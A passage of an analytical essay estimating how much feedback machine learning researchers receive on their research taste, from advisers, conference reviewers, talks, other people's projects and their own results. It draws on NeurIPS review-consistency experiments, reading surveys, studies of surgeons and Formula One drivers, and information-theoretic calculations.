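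A researcher who leads two papers a year and submits each twice before a conference accepts it would get 16 reviews, at four per submission. With three substantial criticisms per review, the researcher would get about 50 criticisms a year. A student who submits one paper once would get about a dozen. These criticisms also arrive before the decision. At NeurIPS 2021, authors saw their reviews about ten weeks after the deadline and waited another eight for the decision.

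Reviews don't always reflect what an expert thought of the paper. The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 noticed reviewers who raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). An author whose score goes up will naturally conclude that her reply convinced the reviewer. In 2026, ICLR's chairs ran two detectors over every review to find those written entirely by a language model. A model's criticism could still be correct, but the author will probably take it for the opinion of an expert who read her paper.

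Authors nevertheless report some benefit from reviews. Rastogi and colleagues cite Frachtenberg and Koster's survey of authors at 56 computer systems conferences, in which 34% found their reviews very helpful for improving the paper, 53% somewhat helpful and 13% not at all helpful. These authors had all had their papers accepted, which probably made their ratings more generous. In the NeurIPS survey, at least 30% of respondents had a higher opinion of their own paper after the review process, even among those whose papers the conference later rejected. However, that survey's response rate was only 12%.

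### Two committees for the same paper

The chairs of NeurIPS have twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two committees that worked independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

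Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. The committees didn't know about the experiment. They disagreed on 203 papers. For 24 of these, one committee unanimously wanted to accept the paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it, so even a unanimous verdict can be partly luck.

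*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a newer estimate from existing data. Huang fitted a statistical model to public scores for 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, then simulated two committees reviewing each paper.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 | ICLR 2025, simulated with four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% | – |
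| Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | 49.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee would accept | 17.5% | 14.9% | – |

The committees did only modestly better than chance. The ICLR figure for accepted papers is lower partly because ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers that reach a decision, so two committees are more likely to accept the same ones. The simulation also probably overstates how consistent committees are. When Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, the simulation with four reviewers predicted 21.9% disagreement, and the real figure was 26.6%. Huang found no robust sign that decisions have become more arbitrary as the field has grown.

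Adding reviewers reduces disagreement only a little. In Huang's simulation of ICLR 2025, going from two reviewers to four lowered it from 30.3% to 24.2%. Greater selectivity makes committees disagree more about which papers to accept. If NeurIPS 2021 had accepted only the papers that its committees chose for talks or special mention, one committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with three in common.

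A single reviewer's score is noisier still. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half the variation in scores to opinions that other reviewers did not share. Huang estimates the reliability of one score at about 0.3, based on how well the two committees' average scores agreed in 2021, which would mean that roughly 70% of the variation came from the particular reviewer. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) drew on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers were consistent about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

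These disagreements are about verdicts and scores. Two committees could reach opposite verdicts and still point out the same weaknesses, and the student would then learn the same things from either. In 2021, however, the two committees mostly raised ethical concerns about different papers. One flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they flagged only three of the same papers. Ethical concerns are an unusually vague category, so reviewers may well agree more about a missing comparison or a mistake in a proof.

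### What one decision is worth

To see what a student can learn from one decision, suppose a quarter of submissions are strong, and a committee accepts a strong paper 65% of the time and any other paper 8.5% of the time. Two such committees would each accept 23% of papers and disagree on 23%, as happened in 2021. Other assumptions would also fit those figures, but these are reasonable.

If the student starts out thinking her paper has a one in four chance of being strong, an acceptance should raise her estimate to 72% and a rejection should lower it to 11%. She learns a fair amount about this paper either way, but the conference rejects more than a third of strong papers, so giving up on a line of work after one rejection would be a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise conclude that authors shouldn't be too discouraged by a rejection.

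Learning which of her habits produce strong papers is much harder. Suppose she changes how she chooses problems, and the share of her papers that are strong doubles from a quarter to a half. Her acceptance rate would rise only from 23% to 37%. For that difference to reach two standard errors, she would need about 80 papers from before the change and 80 from after. If committees were perfectly consistent, she would need only about a third as many, 28 of each, but that is still more than most people lead in a decade.

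Authors' forecasts suggest that people don't learn much from having their papers accepted or rejected. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers, and reminded them that it had accepted about 21% in recent years. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8%. Forecasts above 35% had no relation to whether papers were accepted. Authors invited to be area chairs forecast no better than those invited to be reviewers, although area chairs are generally senior and have received many more decisions on their own work. Both groups did better than authors with no invitation, but that could be because they had read other people's submissions, or because conferences invite people who already have good judgement.

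Predicting acceptance better wouldn't necessarily mean having better taste, since some excellent papers are hard to get accepted. In the same survey, even two co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, about as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions.

### Talks, group meetings and casual comments

There is much less data on spoken feedback. Most of the Stanford students presented their research monthly or quarterly, so four to twelve times a year, counting informal occasions such as a group lunch. Some had never presented. The survey didn't cover what audiences said, but if each presentation brought five useful comments, a student who presented that often would get 20 to 60 a year. Nobody seems to count remarks made over coffee or in a group chat, and these could easily outnumber all other feedback.

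Comments at a group meeting have some advantages over reviews. They come while the student can still change the project, and she can ask colleagues to explain what they meant. The group also offers more points of view than one adviser. But most of its members have thought about her project for only twenty minutes, and few people will say in front of the group that a friend has wasted months of work.

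Putting the estimates together gives a rough range for a year.

| Source of judgement | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, four judgements a meeting | 40 (10 meetings) | 184 (46 meetings) |
| Reviewers, three criticisms a review | 12 (4 reviews) | 48 (16 reviews) |
| Audiences, five comments a presentation | 20 (4 presentations) | 60 (12 presentations) |
| Total | 72 | 292 |

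The surveys and conference records support the numbers of meetings, reviews and presentations reasonably well, but the number of judgements at each is a guess. Many of the judgements will repeat each other. An adviser who dislikes small artificial datasets will object to them in every meeting, and the student will learn little from the tenth objection. Even if only a quarter of the judgements were new to her, she would get between 18 and 73 new ones a year.

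### Do critics teach conformity?

Christian Szegedy made the sharpest objection to learning from critics. In his reply to Olah, he blamed mentors' criticism for most of his errors. He thinks a research idea has to be either ahead of other people's or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the contrary kind takes less skill and more courage. If he is right, a student who learns to predict her mentor's judgments is learning to have the ideas her mentor would have had anyway.

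Olah sees a lot of truth in this, but warns about survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 students each ignore a mentor's objection, and the mentors are right 90% of the time. The 100 students who succeed will have a good story about courage, and people will ask them for advice on research taste, not the 900 who failed. Olah adds that people reach scientific maturity at different times. He suspects many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

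Memory is biased in the same direction. A student who drops a bad idea after a good objection never finds out what the advice saved her, but if a bad objection makes her drop a good idea, she may well find out, because someone else publishes it and it works. Even an honest researcher looking back will therefore overestimate how much harm mentors did.

Sergey Gorbunov, who also replied to Olah, tells students not to listen to advisers at all, though he admits that this advice can be used against itself. He argues that established researchers have their own agendas and that graduate school is the one place where people can fail as often as they need to. But a student who leads three papers in five years can't fail very often.

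ICLR's chairs write that judging a paper's significance is "entirely subjective" and that research communities are defined by their shared taste in problems. A student who learns from reviewers is therefore partly learning what her community likes. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores at NeurIPS 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. Across 414 accepted papers, the two had almost no correlation (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations.

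Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which weakens any correlation with citations, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. If the correlation were 0.3 across all submissions, it would still be about 0.15 among the top quarter. So reviewers seem able to recognise weak work but much less able to tell good work from excellent work. Citations also depend partly on fashion, so they are an imperfect check on whether reviewers are just following fashion.

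Advisers can also hinder a student's taste even when their judgments are right. Olah describes students who contort their interests into something their adviser will accept. They end up with compromises, and they miss the chance to develop taste because they never try out their own. He suggests moving to a group that shares their interests, or adopting the group's interests for a while and exercising good taste within them. He also recommends studying nearby research communities with different taste and working out the best case for their views. Critics from different communities are less likely to share blind spots, so an objection they all make deserves more weight.

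A student can often test a critic's reason before deciding whether to follow the advice. If her adviser expects a data filter to fail because the model already ignores bad examples, she can measure how much those examples affect the model before she builds the filter. If they have a large effect, she can go ahead, and she has found a mistake in her adviser's reasoning that she would have missed if she had simply accepted or ignored the objection.

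## How much can a researcher learn from other people's projects?

The student could also wait for someone else to build a data filter and find out how the idea turned out without spending six months on it. Learning from other people's decisions and results is called vicarious learning, and it lets people learn from far more projects than they could carry out themselves. A typical scientist reads about as many papers in a month as a productive machine learning researcher leads in ten years. How much the student learns from other people's projects depends on whether she forms an opinion before seeing the results and whether she hears about the projects that failed.

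### How many projects a researcher sees

In *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*, Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015) asked academics at five American universities how many articles they had read beyond the abstract in the past month. The mean was 20.66, or about 250 a year, and the median was 15. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each article. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019), an international survey in which a third of the respondents were engineers, found nearly the same mean, 19.9, but a median of 10. Response rates were low (under 8% in the American survey), and people who read more may have been more likely to reply.

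In the international survey, about a third of the articles that people had read most recently were ones they had read before. That leaves about 80 new articles a year for the median respondent and 160 at the mean. These figures cover many fields, and machine learning researchers may read more or less. They certainly skim more papers than they read. A researcher who glances at ten abstracts every working day sees about 2,300 a year, though an abstract seldom tells her much beyond the idea and the best result.

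Researchers also read each other's papers as reviewers. If there is half a paper per author each year, and each paper is submitted twice and gets four reviews each time, that makes four reviews per author a year. Many authors don't review, so those who do must write more, perhaps twelve a year if only a third take part. ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers can also see what experts thought of papers they neither wrote nor reviewed.

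A researcher might also follow the outcomes of 5 to 20 of her colleagues' projects a year, if she has ten colleagues who each finish or abandon two projects a year.

| Projects observed in a year | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers read beyond the abstract | 80 | 160 | International survey, many fields |
| Papers reviewed | 4 | 12 | Calculated from submissions per author |
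| Other papers' public reviews | 0 | 20 | Guess |
| Colleagues' projects | 5 | 20 | Guess |
| Total | 89 | 212 | |

A productive researcher gets about three outcomes a year from her own projects, so she observes 30 to 70 times as many from other people's. Many of those projects overlap, however. If she reads 20 papers on data filtering that use similar models and benchmarks, and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the papers provide about as much evidence as three independent tests of whether filtering works.

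### Judging before knowing

When a student reads a paper, she usually knows from the abstract that the method worked, so she can easily believe that she would have backed the idea too. To learn anything about her own judgement, she has to judge the idea before she sees the result.

Readers often already know more than the abstract tells them. About three quarters of the academics in Tenopir's survey already knew the information in the last article they had read, most often from another article. If that share holds for all 250 readings in a year, only about 64 contain anything new to the reader. The others can still be useful, for instance by explaining a technique. In the survey, 55% of respondents said their last reading had inspired new thinking, but only 6% said it had made them question their own work. If people regularly tested their judgement against what they read, they would probably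 find themselves wrong more often than that.

Olah's exercise of watching other people try your ideas avoids this problem, as long as you have recorded what you expected. Suppose the student lists 50 ideas in January and writes down how likely each is to work, giving data filtering a 30% chance. Over the next year, other groups publish papers on five of her ideas, including data filtering, which works well. That result gives her about 1.7 bits of information, and she can look for what she had overlooked. She has also seen how five of her ideas turned out, compared with three from her own projects. Olah admits in *Research Taste Exercises* that seeing someone else publish your idea can be uncomfortable, but he considers the feedback precious.

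The student learns little about the other 45 ideas. Perhaps nobody tried them, or perhaps several groups did and gave up. If she gave one of them a 90% chance and five groups have since abandoned it, she will probably never find out. She can learn from published work that she was too pessimistic about an idea, as with data filtering, but she will seldom learn that she was too optimistic.

Reviewing is a fairer test of a researcher's judgment, because she has to write down her assessment before she learns the decision, and most of the papers she reads for a conference like NeurIPS will not be published there. But she mostly learns whether other reviewers agreed with her, and reviewers differ so often that a disagreement is weak evidence that she was wrong.

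A researcher can also make predictions while she reads a paper. If she stops after the description of the method and writes down how she expects each experiment to turn out, a paper with ten experiments gives her ten predictions to check in half an hour. Nearly all of them will be about the details of the method, because she already knew that the authors thought the project was worth publishing.

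### What authors leave out

A published paper describes the option its authors chose, but rarely the other problems they considered, the versions they dropped, or how close they came to giving up. Strubell's logs recorded 123 searches behind a single paper, and few authors publish such logs. These omissions matter most to someone learning how to choose problems. She can see which problem the authors picked and that it went well, but not what they turned down, so she has nothing to compare their choice with.

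Projects that fail altogether often don't result in a paper, because researchers have little reason to spend weeks writing up something that didn't work, and conference organizers have little interest in publishing it. This also limits what AI systems can learn from publication records.

In *Two rules for good research taste*, a machine learning researcher describes being drawn as a newcomer to Bayesian machine learning, in which a model keeps track of how uncertain it is, partly because of one published success. When the writer began a doctorate, PILCO was the only successful algorithm of its type, and it succeeded because it estimated its own uncertainty. But PILCO turned out to be "sort of a one-off", and the writer spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning before concluding that it would never work. The writer felt cheated, believing that the professors and experienced postdocs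 must have known and had said nothing.

Many researchers still work on Bayesian methods and would dispute this verdict. Even so, a newcomer could read every successful paper in an area without learning how many experienced researchers had quietly left it.

### How successes mislead a reader

Suppose that in one year, 400 teams try to invent a better model architecture and 100 teams try to improve their training data. One in ten architecture projects works, and three in ten data projects do. Every team that succeeds publishes its result, but only one in ten of the teams that fail does.

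| | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that try | 400 | 100 |
| Successes, all published | 40 | 30 |
| Failures | 360 | 70 |
| Failures published | 36 | 7 |
| True success rate | 10% | 30% |
| Success rate among published papers | 53% | 81% |

A data project is three times as likely to work as an architecture project, but a student who counts successful papers will find 40 on architecture and 30 on data, and may well decide that architecture is the better bet. If she compares success rates among published papers, she will rank the two correctly but expect an architecture project to work about half the time, which is too high. She is then likely to start one without thinking enough about what she will do if it fails.

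Her colleagues can correct part of this. Suppose she hears about 20 of their projects, including failures, and they split between the two areas in the same proportion as the field. Two of the 16 architecture projects and one of the four data projects work. Two successes in 16 is about 300 times more likely if the true success rate is 10% than if it is 53%. A few conversations in her own lab have therefore given her strong evidence against what 76 published papers seemed to show.

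She can't tell from her colleagues' projects which area is better, though, because one success in four is compatible with almost any underlying success rate. Her colleagues may also be unusually good or bad at architecture work, or may all have made the same mistake.

She could do better by finding out how many teams are trying each approach. If she learns from conferences and conversations that about 400 teams are working on architecture and 100 on data, she can divide the published successes by those numbers to estimate the true success rates, even without details of any failures. Her estimates will be rough, but data would still be ahead if they were off by a factor of two. Casual talk about what everyone is working on may therefore be more useful than it seems.

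Colleagues can explain why a project failed, which a count of failures doesn't include. If a colleague tells a researcher that a new architecture worked on small models but stopped working on large ones, she can use that reason to judge the next proposal.

### Surgeons and racing drivers

Other professions offer some evidence on how much people learn from each other's results. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were taking up a new kind of bypass operation, performed without stopping the heart. The data covered 6,516 operations over ten years. KC and colleagues counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in 3% of cases, or fewer than three times per surgeon on average.

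They estimated how a patient's odds of death varied with the numbers of earlier successes and failures by the surgeon and by other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's health, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. Each of the surgeon's own earlier successes was associated with 0.7% lower odds of death, and each earlier failure with 19% higher odds. Each earlier failure by a colleague was associated with 3.5% lower odds, while colleagues' successes had no clear association with the odds of death.

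KC and colleagues explain this by how people assign blame. A surgeon tends to blame her own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, so she doesn't look for a mistake. When a colleague fails, she tends to blame something the colleague did and tries to avoid doing the same. Researchers may behave similarly, blaming careless reviewers when their own papers are rejected but quickly seeing what was wrong with a labmate's.

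Surgeons also did better after their own failures if their colleagues had failed too, possibly because seeing others fail made it easier to admit a mistake. Successes and failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect, so if surgeons learned from other people's failures, they learned from those close enough to hear about in detail.

The comparison with research has several weaknesses. KC and colleagues could not observe what surgeons knew about each other's operations. A hospital might also have changed its procedures after a death, which could have improved its other surgeons' results without their learning anything. Surgeons repeat much the same operation and soon know whether the patient survived, whereas researchers rarely tackle the same problem twice. The study also measured how well surgeons operated, but choosing a research problem is more like deciding whom to operate on.

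The biggest difference is that surgeons nearly always succeed and researchers often fail. KC and colleagues asked whether their findings would hold where success is rare, and gave the search for a cancer cure as an example. *When Success Is Rare and Competitive* (Lapré and Cravey, 2022) studies this question in Formula One racing. It uses 21,487 records from 1950 to 2017, each covering one driver in one race. Only 4.5% of these were wins, and in 30% the car broke down.

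| Earlier experience | Surgeons | Racing drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Own successes | Better | Better |
| Own failures | Worse | Better after car failures, no clear change after driving errors |
| Colleagues' successes | No clear change | Better |
| Colleagues' failures | Better, on weak evidence | No clear change |

A teammate's win raised a driver's chance of winning the next race by 1.8% in relative terms, and a breakdown of the driver's own car raised it by 1.9%. Lapré and Cravey argue that when success is rare, people learn from other people's successes because they have too few of their own. Teammates drive identical cars, so one driver's winning settings are likely to suit the other. Lapré and Cravey think drivers learn from breakdowns because engineers can trace the cause without blaming anyone.

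Research looks more like racing in these respects. Successes are scarce, so the published ones should be worth studying despite the bias in which projects get published. A student should learn more from a labmate's success than from a stranger's, because the student can run the same code on the same machines and ask what the settings were.

However, both studies rely on running totals of past successes and failures, a method with a serious flaw. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) simulated series of 1,000 attempts in which the chance of failure was always 1%, so there was no learning to find. The standard analysis still produced significant effects far more often than it should have. Between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of past successes climbs, and the stretch ends in a failure. This makes past success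 look harmful and past failure look helpful. Strategy Science (2026) gave the paper its best paper award, and the awards committee wrote that the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature.

Bennett and Snyder list the surgeon study as an example of this method, though they don't claim to have refuted it. The flaw is a poor explanation for what KC and colleagues found about surgeons' own records, because it would have made surgeons' own failures look helpful, and the study found the opposite. The benefit from colleagues' failures is more doubtful, because the flaw biases results towards finding such a benefit and the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

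Bennett and Snyder then used a safer method on about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States, testing whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected outcomes for the next patients at the same centre. If anything, the next patient was more likely to die, by 0.74 percentage points on a base of just over 1%, and deaths further back generally made no difference. The records identify the centre but not the surgeon, so they mix a surgeon's own failures with those of colleagues, and the study found no sign of learning from the two combined. The test looked back over ten operations, so it could have missed slower learning. Still, the result leaves little firm evidence that professionals learn much from the failures around them, even when they have strong reasons to.

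### Can people learn by watching?

The more basic objection to counting other people's projects is that people learn by doing. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. They put each pair in a lit carousel, where one kitten walked freely and pulled the other in a small carriage. Both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, avoided a visible drop, and blinked at approaching objects. The kittens that had ridden failed these tests.

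People now use the experiment to argue for the importance of agency, meaning control over the actions that produce one's experience. The argument is that training improves the abilities a learner uses to bring about a result, and a passenger uses hardly any of them. A child who chooses, designs and completes a science project gets feedback on her choice, while a child whose teacher assigns the project learns only how to carry it out. On this view, someone who reads 160 papers a year is a passenger, because other people made all the decisions.

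The kitten experiment does support the narrower claim that some skills require feedback from one's own actions. The walking kitten could learn how each step changed what it saw, which the tests required, but the kitten in the carriage couldn't, because what it saw didn't depend on its own steps. Researchers have skills of this kind too. A researcher can't learn from a paper how long she would take to build a data filter, or what her own training runs look like shortly before they fail. These are partly questions of taste, since a project that suits one researcher may be hopeless for another.

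The student can, however, learn whether data filtering worked by reading a paper about it. The paper describes what the authors did and what happened, and she can connect the two without having done the work. The kittens were also newborns learning to coordinate sight and movement with no earlier experience to draw on, while a researcher who has trained many models can imagine the decisions behind a paper and understand its results in terms of experiments she has run. The kitten experiment can't show how much she learns that way.

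Racing drivers are a closer comparison, because they are skilled adults who already have experience. They did better after collisions between competitors, which they could only watch or study on film. A teammate's win was also associated with 40% to 100% as much improvement as a driver's own win, depending on what Lapré and Cravey controlled for. These figures also come from running totals, so at best they suggest that drivers learn something from watching others.

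How much a reader learns may also depend on how actively she reads. In studies of what Manu Kapur calls productive failure, students who struggled with a problem before their teacher explained it did better on new problems later than students who heard the explanation first. The student does something similar when she decides how she would test a data filter before reading how other researchers tested theirs.

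Other people's projects would be unimportant only if a student learned very little from each one. If she learned a tenth as much from an observed project as from one of her own, the 89 to 212 she sees each year would teach her as much as 9 to 21 of her own, and she completes about three. Her own projects would teach her more in total only if she learned less than about a thirtieth as much from each observed project, assuming she sees 89, or a seventieth as much, assuming she sees 212. That could be true of a paper she skims to find a citation, but it seems unlikely for a colleague's project that she has argued about every week. Reading more papers doesn't remove publication bias, though, because seeing more successes only makes her more confident in the wrong success rate.

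Olah thinks people can't develop taste from theory alone, and he warns against waiting for the perfect problem before starting hands-on work. He suggests that someone stuck at that stage help with another person's project in an area that interests her, which involves her more than watching but less than leading. A student who spends a month on a colleague's data filter makes some of the decisions, sees which versions the colleague abandons, and finds out whether the filter worked, even if nobody writes it up.

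## How much of this feedback helps in choosing projects?

A researcher who has led her own projects for ten years has received thousands of pieces of feedback, but few of them indicated whether a project was worth doing. The table gives a low and a high figure for each source. The figures are based on the assumptions that yearly rates stay constant and that a manager or senior colleague takes over from her adviser after the doctorate.

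| Source | Low | High | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of her own projects | 20 | 30 | One abandoned project a year in the high figure |
| Her own smaller results | 700 | 2,500 | Kwa's journal and Strubell's logs are typical |
| Judgements from an adviser or senior colleague | 400 | 1,840 | Four per meeting |
| Criticisms from reviewers | 120 | 480 | Three per review |
| Comments from audiences | 200 | 600 | Five per presentation |
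| Other people's projects | 890 | 2,120 | The numbers of colleagues' projects and public reviews she follows |
| Total | 2,330 | 7,570 | |

For every project outcome, she gets roughly 115 to 250 other pieces of feedback. That ratio overstates how much she learns from them, because a passing remark counts as much as a finished project. Some of the feedback is wrong, much of it repeats the same mistakes, and most of it isn't about which project to choose.

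### Feedback that is often wrong

Suppose a critic tells the student whether an idea will work, and is right with probability *p*. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, the student gets 1 − H(*p*) bits of information from the verdict. Here H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy, which measures how unsure she still is after hearing the critic. She gets no information from a critic who is right half the time, and one bit from a critic who is always right.

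| Accuracy of a verdict | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed to match one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 73 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 18 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 1 |

If project outcomes are 90% accurate and other people's judgements are 70% accurate, 30 outcomes give about 16 bits of information and 1,000 independent judgements give about 119.

The 90% is probably too high. When poor execution can spoil a good idea, an outcome may carry only 0.15 bits about the idea, and thirty outcomes would carry 4.5. Feedback also carries less information when one answer is more likely than the other beforehand. If a quarter of papers are strong, and a conference committee accepts 65% of those and 8.5% of the rest, which would fit the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, it is right about 85% of the time. The formula gives 0.39 bits for that accuracy. But the committee could be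 right 75% of the time by rejecting everything, so its decision on a paper carries only about 0.22 bits.

A reasonable guess is that a single critic can pick the better of two finished papers 70% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If one paper really is better and the reviewers err independently, each must be right about 73% of the time to agree that often.

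Critics seem to do much worse with ideas that nobody has tried. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts worked on language processing and had written an average of 18.6 papers each. Each of the 45 pairs went to five experts who knew the topic, and each expert spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. If each expert had been right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been right 84% of the time.

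Wen and colleagues also took the best expert on each topic and got 60%, but that isn't much evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get about 69% on average. The experts didn't agree much either. They sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

The test had only 45 pairs, so the majority's true accuracy could easily be above 60%, and Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as challenging. An adviser who has followed a project for months also knows more about it than these experts could learn from two summaries. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes a study in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but this advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

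The student should therefore trust criticism of a finished draft more than predictions about which idea she should spend the next six months on. 1,000 judgements carry 29 bits of information at 60% accuracy, but 7 bits at 55%. That is less than half as much as thirty project outcomes carry at the assumed 90% accuracy.

### A thousand judgements with the same bias

The 119 bits are information about 1,000 separate questions, one for each idea a critic judged. Research taste consists partly of general rules that a researcher can apply to ideas nobody has judged, and she may learn little about any one rule even from many judgements.

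Suppose the student wants to know how far to trust results from small artificial datasets. She averages critics' judgements, hoping that their errors cancel out. If each judgement has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* judgements has error variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent judgements would have error variance σ²/*m*. The two variances are equal when *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which is the same formula for effective sample size as for related training runs.

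| Judgements | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 12 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

With an assumed correlation of *r* = 0.1, a thousand judgements provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Another million would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. She would then learn more about the rule from thirty independent project outcomes than from all 1,000 judgements. In practice, her project outcomes share errors too, because she carried out every project with the same habits.

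The two formulas give such different results because they measure different things. An adviser might be right about 70% of ideas overall while wrongly believing that data filtering never works. His student would still benefit from taking his advice on most ideas, and each verdict would carry as much information on average as the noise formula gives. But if he has rejected fifty filtering ideas, she shouldn't count the rejections as fifty separate pieces of evidence against filtering, because they all come from the same belief.

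A researcher also learns many rules, which makes the overlap less damaging. If her 1,000 judgements are divided equally among 50 rules, and critics' errors are correlated only among judgements about the same rule, the 20 judgements on each rule are equivalent to about seven independent ones. The majority of seven independent judgements, each 70% accurate, is right 87% of the time.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for research advisers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine AI models that had to decide how two sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

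Human annotators did better on the same measure, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. If these were also panels of nine, the correlation between two people's errors was between 0.07 and 0.15, so 0.1 is a plausible figure for people. It may be too low because Kohli took the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. Critics in one research community could share such mistakes.

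Long before AI judges existed, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how precise a set of estimates with related errors can be. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they found that the upper limits on precision tended to be "remarkably low".

The student can reduce overlap by choosing whom she asks. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same critic and 0.02 between judgements by different critics. A thousand judgements from five critics are then worth about 27 independent ones, while 200 judgements from ten critics are worth about 31, so she'd learn slightly more about a rule from a fifth as many judgements.

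She should also collect the critics' opinions before they hear each other's. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people can see each other's predictions, those predictions become more alike and the group can become less accurate. If the adviser speaks first at a group meeting, the six comments that follow may add little to his own.

### Short loops, long loops and wicked environments

Even if all these counts are right, researchers may still get too little feedback on which projects to choose. Nanda argues that researchers improve at each part of taste only as fast as they get feedback on it, which comes quickly for debugging code and slowly for choosing a problem. Getting experiment results quickly doesn't help researchers find out sooner whether they chose a good problem.

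In ten years, the student can complete about 2,500 feedback loops that take one working day each, but only 20 that take six months each. She gets even less feedback if she considers a project worthwhile only once other people have built on it. If that happens three years after a project ends, she will have chosen six more projects before she learns whether her first was worthwhile. After ten years, she will know how 14 of her 20 projects turned out.

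The feedback may also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is plentiful, accurate and comes directly from the action, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In his example of a wicked environment, a New York physician in the early 20th century was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he was predicting, and every case made him more confident.

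Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases a person learns from with the cases she will later have to judge. In a kind environment the two match, apart from random error. A student who has watched a hundred training runs and is about to start another is in a fairly kind environment. When she chooses a project, the mismatch can take several forms:

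- Because of survivorship bias, she has seen mostly projects that worked.
- She may see projects that succeeded because somebody believed in them. If an adviser gives his favourite idea to his best student and lets her use most of the hardware, it will probably do well, and he will conclude that he has an eye for ideas.
- She may stop looking too early, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. If three in ten projects in a good area work, seven in ten newcomers will fail on their first attempt. Those who then leave the area for good will never find out that they were wrong about it.

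As Hogarth and colleagues point out, larger samples might not help when the mismatch is systematic.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied experts who used it well, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning that it offers reliable cues with a stable relation to what happens next. People must also be able to learn these cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

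Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein and his colleagues found that the commanders usually considered only one course of action, imagined how it would go, and used it if they saw no problem. Nurses in intensive care could tell that a premature baby had an infection before blood tests detected it. People who pick individual stocks don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that could have served as a cue.

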